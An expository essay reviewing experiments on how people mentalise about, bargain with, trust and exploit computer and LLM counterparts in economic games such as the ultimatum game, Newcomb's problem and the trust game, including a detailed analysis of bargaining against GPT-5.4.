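People seem to revise their beliefs about a computer partner as they play. In *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008), six people played a stag hunt, in which a hunter can catch a rabbit alone for 10 points or help a partner corner a stag for 20 points each. One computer partner mostly went after rabbits, and another chased the stag even when a rabbit was close. A model in which players kept revising their view of the partner explained their moves better than models in which they didn't. Yoshida and colleagues also point out that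 players who care about the partner's payoff could cooperate just as much without inferring anything about the partner, so cooperation with an AI is weak evidence of what a person believes about it.

In *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar model on 553 people who played versions of rock-paper-scissors against humans or programs. Each program reasoned to a fixed depth for 40 rounds, and about 78% of participants worked out the depth. However, participants couldn't tell the programs from people, and those in the brain scanner had been told that their opponents were human. The result is good evidence that people can infer a machine's depth of reasoning when they take it for a person, but they may not make the same effort when they know it is a machine.

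### Machines in the brain scanner

Early brain-imaging studies suggested that people think less about a partner's thoughts and intentions when the partner is a machine. McCabe, Houser and colleagues (2001), in *A functional imaging study of cooperation in two-person reciprocal exchange*, scanned people playing trust games with humans and computers. In seven players who consistently tried to cooperate with the human, areas of the prefrontal cortex were more active when they played the human than when they played the computer. Five players who didn't cooperate showed no significant difference.

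Gallagher, Jack and colleagues (2002), in *Imaging the Intentional Stance in a Competitive Game*, had volunteers play rock-paper-scissors against what they thought was either the experimenter or a computer. The opponent's moves were random in both cases, so any difference in brain activity came from what volunteers believed about their opponent. Only one region, the anterior paracingulate cortex, was more active when volunteers thought they were playing the experimenter. Earlier studies had linked this region to mentalising.

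But people had very little reason to attribute mental states to these computers. McCabe's players knew the fixed probabilities of the computer's choices, and Gallagher's volunteers thought theirs followed simple rules. In *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues (2020) therefore varied separately whether an opponent was presented as human and whether it was presented as having intentions. They told 24 students that they would face, at different times, a professional rock-paper-scissors player, a person following a script, an AI that could analyse their strategy, and a computer following a script. All four actually played at random.

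The brain's mentalising regions responded more to opponents that students thought were trying to win, whether human or computer. Believing that the opponent was human made a difference in only two of these regions. People may therefore mentalise less with computers largely because they assume computers aren't trying to outwit them. An LLM that haggles over a price seems closer to an AI that analyses strategy than to a scripted computer, so the older results probably underestimate how much people mentalise with it.

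A machine's manner may matter as well as its supposed abilities. *Beyond human-likeness* (Jastrzab, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2024) reports brain scans of 42 people who thought they were playing a human, a humanoid robot, a more mechanical-looking robot and a computer. Brain regions involved in mentalising generally responded most to the human. Participants found the mechanical-looking robot more fun and more competitive than the humanoid, and the brain data fitted slightly better when the researchers ranked the mechanical-looking robot closer to the human. This analysis was exploratory, and the mentalising regions' responses to the two robots didn't differ significantly during play.

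Participants also rated the four opponents as about equally strategic, even though Jastrzab and colleagues had stressed that the computer chose at random. *Task-dependent increases and decreases of BOLD signal* (2026) similarly reports that players read intentions into an opponent in a game whose outcomes were fixed in advance. People can therefore mentalise too much as well as too little.

Brain scans are limited evidence of misjudgement. As Buergi and colleagues note, activity in the temporoparietal junction, one of the main regions in this research, isn't specific to mentalising. Most of these experiments also can't show whether mentalising less with a machine costs players money, because the opponent's moves are random and thinking harder about its intentions can't help anyone win more often.

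### Machines that seem to plan or feel

Psychologists often divide the idea of a mind into agency, the ability to make plans and carry them out, and experience, the ability to have sensations and emotions. In *The Importance of Cognition and Affect for Artificially Intelligent Decision Makers*, De Melo, Gratch and Carnevale (2014) varied both in an ultimatum game. People offered more money to agents that seemed to decide according to their intentions than to those that seemed to decide at random, and they also offered more to agents that expressed emotion.

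An agent that accepts or refuses by chance is no more likely to accept a higher offer, so the best response is to offer as little as possible. The lower offers to random agents therefore needn't reflect a mistake or a lack of concern. Proposers may have offered more to emotional agents because they cared more about an agent that seemed to have feelings, or because they expected it to refuse a low offer out of anger.

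*Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* (2024) helps to separate these causes by adding a dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other has no say. People gave more to bots that seemed more able to feel. Since the recipient couldn't respond, this suggests a change in preferences. Lee, Lucas and Gratch, in *Comparing Mind Perception in Strategic Exchanges*, also found that people gave more to agents with emotional capacity in a dictator game. Perceived agency increased trust in the trust game, where the trustor's earnings depend on what the bot does next. That fits a change in beliefs better, although some trustors may send money out of kindness.

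People can also treat a counterpart's emotional expressions as evidence of what it will do. In de Melo and Terada's *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (2019), 945 people in the United States and Japan played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with what they thought was either a person or a machine. The counterpart was always a program that defected first and then copied the participant's last move, and it had a virtual face typical of one of the two countries. In the cooperative version, the face showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after the program exploited the participant. The competitive version swapped these two expressions.

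In de Melo and Terada's experiment, participants who saw a face from the other culture cooperated 41% of the time with supposed humans and 34% with machines. *The Prisoner's Dilemma paradigm provides a neurobiological framework* (2021) reports a larger gap, of 46% against 34%. When the face in de Melo and Terada's experiment was from the participant's own culture, the gap disappeared because cooperation rose by roughly three points with machines and fell by four with humans, to about 37% with both. De Melo and Terada suggest that people may be especially cooperative towards humans from another group to avoid seeming prejudiced.

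The expressions mattered more than the label. Participants cooperated about 45% of the time when the program showed cooperative faces and 29% when it showed competitive ones, although its strategy was the same. A participant who took the competitive faces as a sign of hostility could earn much less as a result. With the payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, always defecting against this program would earn 60 over 20 rounds, while cooperating until the last round and then defecting would earn 98.

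A smile after mutual cooperation is evidence of goodwill only if friendly counterparts are more likely to smile than selfish ones. A designer can add the same smile to any program, so people should give it little weight. They do discount it when the machine plays harshly enough. *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation* (2020) reports that expressions affected cooperation with a generous strategy but had no effect with an extortionate one.

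### Humanlike chatbots and the trust game

If apparent feelings can change how people treat a machine, a more humanlike chatbot might also attract more trust. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and chatted for at least four minutes about everyday topics such as food. The most humanlike version had a name and a human emoji, varied its response speed, wrote informally and showed warmth. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and a neutral, factual tone. Both ran on GPT-4o.

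Each participant then played a trust game as the trustor, with the chatbot as trustee and 100 points worth real money. The humanlike design raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by about 0.4 on a five-point scale, but it had no detectable effect on the amount people sent. The difference in that amount between the most and least humanlike versions was 0.002 standard deviations. A further test ruled out a difference as large as 0.2, although a smaller effect remains possible.

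One reason may be that a friendly chat about food reveals little about whether a chatbot will share money. Participants also knew that the chatbot's aim was to maximise its own points, and this probably influenced them more than its manner did. Sellers rarely announce that aim, so a warm style might have more effect in a real negotiation. Another explanation, from Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, is that the design changed how human the chatbot seemed without making it seem more competent or intelligent.

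They also emphasise differences between countries. Brazilians said they trusted the more humanlike chatbot more, while Japanese participants said they trusted one of the humanlike versions less. These examples concern reported trust, not the points participants sent, and each version had only about 100 participants per country.

People's answers about a chatbot's mind also depend on how researchers ask. In an earlier survey of 1,100 people in ten countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that 75% rated the chatbot as conscious when given a scale, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when describing in their own words what made it seem human or not. Participants talked mostly about the flow of the conversation, whether the chatbot understood them and how fast it replied.

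### Believing that an AI can predict you

People may also believe that an AI knows what they are about to do. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, studied this belief with a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. The prediction is fixed before the participant chooses.

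In the first study, 41% of participants took only Box B (one-boxing) with the AI, compared with 26% when a random wheel decided what went into the box. In a larger second study, 42% to 45% one-boxed with the AI and 15% with a random generator. Chatting with the AI beforehand made no significant difference.

If the AI can't predict people, Box B is just as likely to be full whichever option they choose, and leaving Box A behind throws away $1. If the AI is always right, however, everyone who takes only Box B leaves with $3 and everyone who takes both leaves with $1. One-boxing is therefore a clear mistake only when the AI can't predict the person well enough. If S is the sure amount, L the larger one and p the AI's accuracy, then

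expected earnings from Box B alone = pL

expected earnings from both boxes = S + (1 − p)L

and one-boxing pays more when p > (L + S)/(2L). Here the threshold is 4/6, or about 67%.

This calculation uses evidential reasoning, which treats a person's choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. Philosophers who favour causal reasoning reject it even for a perfect predictor, because the choice can't change what is already in the box and taking both always adds $1. How much people lose by misjudging the AI depends on the same dispute. If the AI's "real play" means the contents of the box, one-boxing always costs $1. If it means the AI's method of prediction, one-boxing is the best response when that method is accurate enough.

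The AI in these experiments made no real predictions. In the first study, it "predicted" that every participant would take only Box B, so doing that was a mistake on either view and earned participants $3 instead of the $4 they could have had by taking both boxes.

A belief error explains only part of the one-boxing. In the second study, participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, although they had no information about it. At 62%, the expected payoff is $1.86 for Box B alone and $2.14 for both boxes, so even evidential reasoning favours taking both. One-boxers and two-boxers also gave similar estimates, and Naito and Shirado conclude that the two groups differed mainly in how they reasoned. They don't consider one-boxing irrational in itself. That defence holds for one-boxers who put the accuracy above 67%, but a one-boxer who held the average belief made a choice error.

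Some participants seem to have been confused. Several said they expected the AI to predict the cautious choice of both boxes, so they took only Box B. If they were right about the prediction, Box B was empty and they earned nothing, while taking both boxes would still have paid something.

Naito and Shirado estimate that one-boxing reduced earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%. About 43% of participants gave up $1, an average loss of 43 cents across all participants. That loss is 10.7% of the $4 available if Box B is full and 42.9% of the $1 available if it is empty. Across the two studies, 18% gave up the dollar even when a random device filled the box, so the AI accounts for about 25 of the 43 cents.

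The effect also occurs when the predictor is human. In a third study, participants read hypothetical stories, including one about a company that makes job offers only to candidates it predicts won't interview elsewhere. They chose the equivalent of one-boxing in 27% of cases when an AI made the prediction, 37% when a human expert did, and 11% when nobody did.

In the last study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the results after each. The AI always predicted one-boxing for half of them and two-boxing for the other half. In the second group, one-boxing declined but was still at 31% in the final round. As more people in that group took both boxes, the AI's accuracy across the two groups rose from 51% to 59%, even though its predictions never changed.

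A fixed prediction can therefore look like foresight, much as the fixed rule in the trust game looked like goodwill. Suppose a participant in the second group starts by giving a 10% chance that the AI is a genuine predictor with 90% accuracy, and otherwise assumes that it is right half the time by luck. They take both boxes in each of the first four rounds, and the AI is right every time. The probability that it is a genuine predictor rises to 54%, and its expected accuracy to 72%, which is above the threshold. By evidential reasoning, the participant should take only Box B in the fifth round, but the box will be empty.

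## Offers and rejections in two-party bargaining

In the ultimatum game, a responder who turns down a low offer gives up some money to take a larger sum away from the proposer. This makes some sense against a person, who chose to be mean and will feel the loss. But a machine may not have chosen anything, and its share may go to nobody. Researchers have compared human and machine proposers since the 1990s, at first with computers that only announced an offer and more recently with LLMs that can refuse and make counteroffers.

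### Low offers from computers

Blount (1995) found in *When social outcomes aren't fair* that responders accept unequal offers more often when a computer draws the offer at random than when another participant chooses it. In the random condition, another participant still received the rest of the money, so refusing an offer punished someone who had not chosen it.

In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues, 2003), 19 people in a brain scanner accepted or rejected ten offers from a computer and one offer from each of ten people they had just met. Both sets of offers divided $10 in the same ways: five equal splits, one offer of $3, two of $2 and two of $1. The offers that seemed to come from people followed a preset list. Participants accepted every equal split, but they refused offers of $1 and $2 significantly more often when they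 thought a person had made them. The anterior insula, a brain region that other studies link to anger and disgust, responded more to unfair offers from people than to the same offers from the computer.

Responders went easier on the computer because they no longer wanted to reduce the other side's earnings, which is a change in preference rather than a mistake. Refusing $1 from a person costs the responder $1 and the proposer $9, which may be worthwhile to someone who wants to punish greed. Refusing $1 from the computer also costs the responder $1 but takes nothing from any other participant. Responders who accept the computer's offer earn more and have no reason to regret it.

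People's refusals of unequal offers from computers are harder to explain. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* points out that Sanfey and colleagues' participants refused many such offers, although no person would have got the larger share. *Fairness is based on quality not just quantity* reports that some people also refused a computer's offers when these gave them less desirable coins, though refusals were more common when a person made the offer. People may dislike having less than the other side, even when the other side is a computer. They may also refuse out of pride, since some people turn down unfair offers even in games where the proposer keeps their share regardless.

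Being lenient with a machine can affect other people later. In the four experiments of *AI-induced indifference* (2,425 participants), people blamed an AI less than a human for an unfair allocation. After an unfair allocation from an AI, they were also less willing to pay to punish an unfair human in a separate decision.

### Alternating offers with GPT-5.4

Responders in these experiments could only accept or reject an offer. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, also let them make counteroffers. They recruited 78 people at the University of Osaka, most of them undergraduates, and each played ten rounds. In every round, two players divided 100 points, each worth 40 yen. Random draws decided who moved first in each round and, at the end, which round counted for payment.

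The first mover makes an offer. A second mover who refuses it makes a counteroffer, and a first mover who refuses the counteroffer makes a final offer. If the second mover refuses that too, both get nothing. Points lose value with delay, especially for the second mover. In the second stage, a point is worth 0.6 to the first mover and 0.4 to the second mover, and in the third stage it is worth 0.36 and 0.16.

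Fu and colleagues divided the participants into three groups of 26. One group played against other people, whom the software reshuffled every round. Another played against GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, and knew that the model's points would go to nobody. The third also played against GPT-5.4, but the model's points could become another participant's pay. The prompt gave the model the rules and told it to earn as many points as possible. GPT-5.4 could see what had happened earlier in the same round but had no memory of previous rounds.

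If both players care only about their own points and accept when they have nothing to gain by refusing, the subgame-perfect equilibrium takes three steps to find:

1. In the third stage, the second mover gets nothing by refusing, so the first mover can keep all 100 points. These are worth 100 × 0.36 = 36.
2. In the second stage, the first mover will therefore accept any counteroffer worth at least 36. The second mover has to offer 36/0.6 = 60 points and keeps 40, which are worth 40 × 0.4 = 16.
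3. In the first stage, the second mover will accept anything worth at least 16. The first mover offers 16 and keeps 84.

With discount factors δ₁ for the first mover and δ₂ for the second, the general formula is

opening offer = 100 × δ₂ × (1 − δ₁) = 100 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 16.

Almost nobody opened at 16. People offered an average of 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. After adjusting for age, sex and other personal characteristics, the gap was about 3.8 points. This is smaller than the gap in Godazgar and colleagues' three-player bargaining, where players labelled "AI" received about 8 points less for every 100 at stake.

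GPT-5.4 was much more predictable than any person when it moved first. In the group where its points went to nobody, it offered 40 in 128 of 130 rounds. Outside the experiment, Fu and colleagues asked the model for 260 opening offers and its reasons for them. It chose 40 about three-quarters of the time and 16 in 10% of cases.

In one typical explanation, GPT-5.4 reasoned that a second mover who refused could get at most 16, the value of all 100 points in the third stage, so an offer of 40 would look attractive. But a second mover who refuses could earn as much as 40 in the second stage, if the first mover agreed to take nothing. The model's 16 matches the equilibrium only because 1 − δ₁ happens to equal δ₂ in this game.

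### Why people offered the AI less

Fu and colleagues interpret the lower offers to GPT-5.4 as a sign that people care less about being fair to a machine. The number of equal splits supports this interpretation. First movers offered exactly 50 in 27 of 130 rounds against people, but in only 9 against the AI. If first movers would otherwise have offered about 38 in the 18 extra rounds, these equal splits account for roughly half of the gap in average offers.

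However, offers hardly changed, averaging 38.3, when the AI's points could go to a person. If people had offered less because nobody would receive the money, we might expect offers to recover once somebody could receive it.

This isn't strong evidence against a change in preferences, because a first mover can care about the beneficiary and still offer no more. Each point added to an offer that the AI would accept anyway goes from the first mover to the beneficiary. In von Schenk and colleagues' model, giving up that point is worthwhile only if β, the weight on the other side's earnings, is above 0.5, and they put it at about 0.25 for machines that earned for a person. A first mover with that weight would offer only what the AI was likely to accept, much as a selfish one would.

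The other possible explanation is that people expected GPT-5.4 to settle for less. Participants who played against it were slightly more likely to say afterwards that they had tried to find the lowest offer it would accept, although the difference was marginally significant. Nobody asked them beforehand how low an offer they thought it would accept, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

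Offering less to the AI was also good strategy, whatever the reason for it, because the first mover lost less if it refused. After refusing an offer, GPT-5.4 made counteroffers averaging 58 points, worth about 35 to the first mover. People who refused another person's offer proposed only 27 on average, worth about 16. Of the 15 rounds in which one person refused another's opening offer, only one ended in agreement at the second stage, and 11 ended with both players getting nothing.

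### The most profitable offer

To find out what GPT-5.4 would accept, Fu and colleagues gave it every possible opening offer from 0 to 100, 100 times each. It almost always refused very low offers and almost always accepted offers of 39 or more. When it refused, it usually offered the first mover 60 points, which are worth 36. If it accepts an offer of x with probability a, and the first mover takes the 60 points when it refuses, then

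average earnings = a × (100 − x) + (1 − a) × 36.

| Opening offer | Chance that GPT-5.4 accepts | First mover's average earnings | Cost of misjudgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30% | 48.0 | 13.5 |
| 30 | 62% | 57.1 | 4.4 |
| 34 | 84% | 61.2 | 0.3 |
| 38 | 98% | 61.5 | 0 |
| 50 | about 100% | 50.0 | 11.5 |

An offer of 38 is the most profitable of these, although 34 does about as well. With only 100 runs per offer, the acceptance rates aren't precise enough to show which is better, and an offer between them may be slightly better than either.

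A first mover who expected GPT-5.4 to reason perfectly would open by offering 16 or 17. GPT-5.4 would almost certainly refuse, and the first mover would end up with little more than 36 points. They would lose about 25 points by overrating its rationality, twice as many as they would lose by treating it like a fair-minded person and offering half.

The mistake is understandable, because refusing such offers makes no sense for a player who wants as many points as possible. When GPT-5.4 turns down 30 and proposes to give the first mover 60, it keeps 40 points that are worth only 16 to it. Such refusals are choice errors by the standard of the model's own instructions. The model loses points in the round where it makes them, but anyone who knows about them has to offer it around 38 instead of 16.

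Participants who moved first against GPT-5.4 earned 56.3 points on average when its points went to nobody. This is about 5 points less than they would have earned by offering 38, a difference of roughly 210 yen if that round counted for payment. The average session paid about 2,300 yen.

First movers' average offer of 38.2 was almost exactly right, but the individual offers were too spread out. GPT-5.4 refused 20 of the 130 offers, and 13 other offers gave it half the points or more, at least 12 more than necessary. If it had accepted every offer, first movers would have averaged 61.8, so refusals account for most of the points they lost. The average offer can therefore be a poor guide to how well people understand an AI. If half of a group offered 26 and half offered 50, the average would also be 38, even though everyone had misjudged what the AI would accept.

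First movers who faced other people earned less, 51.4 on average. Their higher offers account for about 3.5 points of the 5-point gap between the two groups, and their greater losses from rejections account for the rest.

The figure of 38 applies to one model, one prompt and one set of discount factors. *How does AI Distribute the pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) found that LLMs differ widely in the ultimatum game. Some play close to the equilibrium, others imitate human fairness, and a few proposals give the other side more than half. As proposers, the models also gave up more money when the responder was human.

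### Refusals that punish nobody

Fu and colleagues count any offer below 50 as unfair. Second movers accepted 85.3% of unfair opening offers from people and 86.0% of those from GPT-5.4. When the AI's points could go to another participant, they accepted 97.6% of its unfair opening offers.

In the human group, refusing an offer took points from the person who made it. In one AI group, refusing took points from nobody, and in the other it took them from a beneficiary who had not made the offer. People refused offers from the AI whose points went to nobody about as often as they refused offers from people. This suggests that they did not refuse only to punish, because they would then have accepted nearly everything that AI offered.

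No belief about how GPT-5.4 would play the rest of the round could have made refusing 40 profitable. Even if it had accepted a counteroffer of zero, the second mover's 100 points would have been worth only 40 by then, which is what GPT-5.4 had usually offered. Participants are also unlikely to have misunderstood the rules, because they had to pass a quiz that included this kind of calculation, though they could retry a question until they got it right.

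In the group where the AI's points went to nobody, second movers refused 18 offers. On average, their counteroffers gave the AI 19 points and would have left the second movers with 32 if the AI had accepted. The group's average earnings imply that they ended up with about 16, so each refusal cost them about 24 points, or some 950 yen if that round counted. The AI must have rejected many of the counteroffers, which suggests that these participants also expected it to accept lower offers than it would.

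A dislike of having less than the other side could justify some of the refusals. Suppose a second mover's satisfaction is

own earnings − α × (counterpart's earnings − own earnings)

when they are behind, and equal to their own earnings otherwise. Accepting 40 while the AI gets 60 is worth 40 − 20α. Someone who expects a counteroffer to succeed and leave them with 32 should refuse if α is above 0.4. With the 16 points that refusers typically got, α would have to be at least 1.2. A mild dislike of inequality can therefore explain the decision only when combined with a belief error about what the AI would accept.

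Some participants may instead have been trying to teach the AI to make better offers. Fu and colleagues told them which model they faced, but didn't show them the prompts or state in the instructions that the model kept no memory of earlier rounds. Turning down 40 in an early round could seem worthwhile to someone who expected the AI to offer 50 next time.

People also seem to have refused the AI's offers for different reasons than they refused other people's. Those who bargained with people reported more anger and disappointment, and were more likely to say they had rejected or retaliated against unfair offers. Nearly all of the AI's offers were exactly 40, while people's varied, but adjusting for offer size doesn't reveal a difference in acceptance between the two groups.

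The high acceptance rate in the group with a human beneficiary looks like concern for other people. Fu and colleagues told participants that their own pay had an even chance of depending on what an AI in the same role earned from another participant. They didn't say outright that the AI's points could pay someone else, but 24 of the 26 participants said they understood that the rule worked both ways. The rule halved each participant's stake in their own result, so they lost less expected pay by refusing an offer, yet they refused less often. Some may also have accepted because they hoped others would do the same for the AI that might determine their own pay.

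But 15 of the 26 said the rule hadn't affected their decisions much, and the comparison is between 18 refusals and 3, so a few stubborn people could account for much of the difference. The test behind Fu and colleagues' strongest result (p < 0.001) treats every decision as independent, although each person made several. When the analysis allows for this, the effect is still statistically significant, but only at the 5% level.

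### What people expected

Before the first round, Fu and colleagues asked participants to predict the opening offers and the number of bargaining stages. People in both AI groups overestimated how much GPT-5.4 would offer. They didn't expect it to be significantly more or less generous than a person.

They also overestimated what human first movers would offer in their own session, where everyone was playing against the AI. People who expected to play against each other did not significantly overestimate offers. All three groups predicted similar human offers, but actual offers to the AI were lower, so participants apparently didn't foresee that others would offer less to a machine.

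All three groups also expected bargaining to take longer than it did. Between 85% and 91% of rounds ended with the first offer. The error was larger in the group whose AI earned for nobody than in the human group. Some of this bias may come from the question, which allowed answers from 1 to 3. The true averages were between 1.1 and 1.3, so people could guess far too high but only slightly too low.

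People did mispredict offers, but most of these errors can't have harmed them directly. A second mover sees the offer before answering it, so a wrong prediction does harm only if it changes the answer. People who had overestimated the AI's offer were no more likely to refuse it, but those who had overestimated human offers were, perhaps because they judged the AI by what they thought a person would give.

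Expecting a long negotiation seems to have done more harm. Participants who overestimated the number of stages were less likely to accept unfair offers, and refusing offers lowered their payoffs. Someone who thinks an AI's first offer is only the start of the bargaining will naturally turn it down and wait for a better one. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and participants earned nothing for accurate predictions. Some may have predicted more stages because they had already decided to bargain hard.

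### What changed over ten rounds

First movers offered less with practice, whether they faced people or GPT-5.4. Offers to the AI fell by about a point per round, which, given the average, implies that they started at around 43 and ended near 33. People therefore began by offering the AI more than they needed to and finished slightly below the most profitable range.

Across all three groups together, this learning changed how people played without raising their earnings, as Fu and colleagues conclude. But one of their regressions separates the human group from the two AI groups. In that regression, first movers' earnings against GPT-5.4 rose significantly, by about 0.7 points per round, or 6 points over the session. Against people, earnings fell by about half a point per round, although the difference between these trends is only marginally significant. Experience appears to have helped people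 exploit a counterpart whose behavior stayed the same, while human second movers kept refusing low offers even as first movers lowered them.

Second movers also learned. Acceptance of the AI's unfair offers fluctuated in the first five rounds and then stayed close to 100%, while acceptance of unfair offers from people changed much less. In the last five rounds, second movers were significantly more willing to accept unfair offers from an AI whose points went to nobody than from a person. This difference developed during the session and is not visible in the overall rates of 85.3% and 86.0%, which are nearly equal.

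Fu and colleagues suggest that people came to see unfair human offers as deliberate and kept punishing them, but saw the AI's offers as less blameworthy. Another possibility is that GPT-5.4 kept offering 40 regardless of what the participant had done before, and people noticed that refusing didn't change anything. Both explanations predict the same pattern, but testing people with an AI that remembered refusals and raised its offers would help tell the explanations apart, because people would then have a reason to keep refusing even if they didn't blame the AI.

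### Why the experiments disagree

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found that proposers offered less when an LLM made the responder's decision, which is consistent with the lower offers in Osaka. But Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike.

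Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022), in *For What It's Worth*, found that people strongly preferred human opponents. Borthakur, Diep and Plaks (2025), in *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts*, found that people refused bad offers more often from an AI than from a human. Sanfey and colleagues found the opposite with computers. The experiments gave people different tasks, which may explain some of the conflict.

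| Experiment | What participants did | How they treated machines compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Sanfey and colleagues | Answered a single offer from each person, and ten from a computer | Refused the lowest offers less often |
| Ozkes and colleagues | Made or answered offers in a one-shot game | Little difference |
| Erlei and colleagues | Chose an opponent and bargained with it | Mostly avoided the AI, and demanded more from it |
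| Borthakur and colleagues | Answered offers over 21 rounds | Refused bad offers more often and generous offers less often |
| Fu and colleagues | Made and answered offers over ten rounds, with counteroffers | Offered less; refused about equally often at first and less often later |

Ozkes and colleagues told people that the algorithm imitated human behaviour, told them that it maximised its own gains, or gave no explanation. This made little difference. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people hold strong beliefs about how machines bargain, since people with such beliefs should make different offers to an algorithm that imitates humans than to one that maximises its gains. However, like von Schenk and colleagues, they found that people gave up more of their own earnings when the algorithm's earnings went to a person.

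Erlei and colleagues instead asked whom people would rather face. In an ultimatum game with 480 participants, responders could bargain with a human, a human who had an AI adviser, or an AI that acted alone for a human proposer. Most chose a human. A person received the proposer's share in every case, so responders didn't avoid the AI out of concern that its earnings would go to waste.

Responders also predicted how each opponent would behave, and earned money for accuracy. Most chose the human when their predictions made that the more profitable choice, but most also avoided the autonomous AI when their predictions favoured it. A belief error can't explain this avoidance, because by their own forecasts they were giving up money. It could be a choice error, but it occurred mainly when the AI was the better option, which looks more like a dislike of having a machine decide. If so, they gave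 up money for something they wanted and made no mistake. Someone with this dislike can still bargain normally when an experimenter assigns them to an AI, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict Ozkes and colleagues.

Borthakur and colleagues' results for generous offers are the easier half to explain. People were more likely to refuse an offer of more than their share when it came from a human than when it came from an AI. Accepting such an offer leaves the other player worse off, which matters less to someone who cares little about a machine's earnings. Taking the extra money from an AI then reflects a change in preferences, and people earn more by doing so.

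The higher refusal rate for bad offers from an AI is harder to reconcile with the other experiments and with the finding that people blame AI less for unfairness. Participants also felt worse after a bad offer from the AI than after one from a human, so they weren't simply calculating. Perhaps people find it more insulting to get less than a machine. The 21 rounds may also matter, because anyone who thinks the AI will learn from a refusal has a reason to turn down bad offers. In Osaka, people played only ten rounds and made most of their refusals of the AI in the first half.

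## Trusting an AI and taking advantage of it

An AI that receives a low offer can refuse it, as GPT-5.4 sometimes did in Osaka. But in a single round of the trust game, an AI that has sent its money can't punish a trustee who keeps everything, and that trustee earns more than one who shares. A player who defects in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is also safe from punishment. Whether people take advantage of a machine in these games depends mostly on whether they want to. If the same two players meet again, it also depends on how people expect the machine to respond.

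### Exploiting simple programs

People were taking advantage of computer players long before LLMs existed. In many of the experiments that March reviewed, participants learned to exploit the program, even when they knew little about it beforehand and it adjusted to their choices. But in one experiment on competing firms, participants outperformed several simple learning programs and couldn't beat one that worked by imitation.

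In early prisoner's dilemma experiments, people cooperated more with programs that cooperated more often. But tit-for-tat and similar programs, which answer defection with defection, were much better at getting people to cooperate than programs that cooperated at a fixed rate. In a 1993 experiment by Andreoni and Miller, participants who had just a 50% chance of facing a tit-for-tat program still cooperated more than participants who could only face each other.

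So the selfishness that March found doesn't always lead people to defect, because a selfish person has good reason to cooperate with a program that retaliates. But most of these participants already knew the program's strategy.

### Expecting cooperation without returning it

People might cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to cooperate less, or because they are more willing to take advantage of a cooperative machine than of a cooperative person. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in nine experiments with online workers in the United States. Participants played a game once, against either an anonymous person or an AI, and in most of the games they also predicted what the other player would do. The AI cooperated as often as people in the same role had cooperated with each other.

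In the trust game, both players got 30 points if the trustor kept the money. If the trustor sent it, the trustee could share it, giving each player 70, or keep everything, getting 100 and leaving the trustor with nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, players got 70 each if both cooperated and 30 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 100 and the other got nothing. Each point was worth two cents.

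| Game and role | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, trustor | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, trustee | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant, but participants were much less likely to cooperate with the AI when they could gain by exploiting it. The clearest evidence comes from the trustees, who already knew that the other player had trusted them and were choosing between a certain 70 points for sharing and a certain 100 for keeping the money. Of these trustees, 75% shared with a person, but only 34% shared with an AI. A belief error can't explain this gap, because the trustees didn't have to predict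 what the other player would do. A choice error is also unlikely, since keeping the money is the best response for anyone who cares only about their own earnings, so the remaining explanation is a change in preferences.

Von Schenk and colleagues' estimates of how much people care about a counterpart's earnings fit this result well. A trustee who puts a weight of β on the other side's earnings values keeping everything at 100 × (1 − β) and sharing at 70, and so shares only if β is above 0.3. Their estimate of β is 0.35 for people, but both estimates for machines are below 0.3, even the 0.25 for machines that earned for a person. The average trustee might therefore not share with a machine even when a person receives its earnings.

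In the prisoner's dilemma, expectations could have mattered more, because participants moved without knowing the other player's choice. Among those who expected cooperation, 71% cooperated with a person and 54% with the AI. Among those who expected defection, about 17% cooperated in both groups. If participants facing the AI had expected cooperation as often as those facing a person, but had otherwise behaved the same, about 38% of them would have cooperated instead of 36%. Applying the AI group's expectations to the participants who faced a person gives a slightly larger effect, but expectations still account for less than four percentage points of the 12- or 13-point gap in cooperation.

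Trustors misjudged the AI, though no more than they misjudged people. Nearly half expected the AI to keep the money, but it shared 75% of the time. Sending the money therefore earned a trustor about 53 points on average, while keeping it earned 30. The 22% of trustors who kept their money gave up about 23 points each, or 45 cents.

Another possible motive is a wish to beat the machine, which Karpus and colleagues tested with the stag hunt. In their version, a player who defects against a cooperator earns 50 instead of 100 but leaves the other with nothing. Someone who mainly wanted to finish ahead of the AI would defect, but most participants cooperated. In Chicken, where defecting against a cooperator earns 100 instead of 70, participants did cooperate less with the AI.

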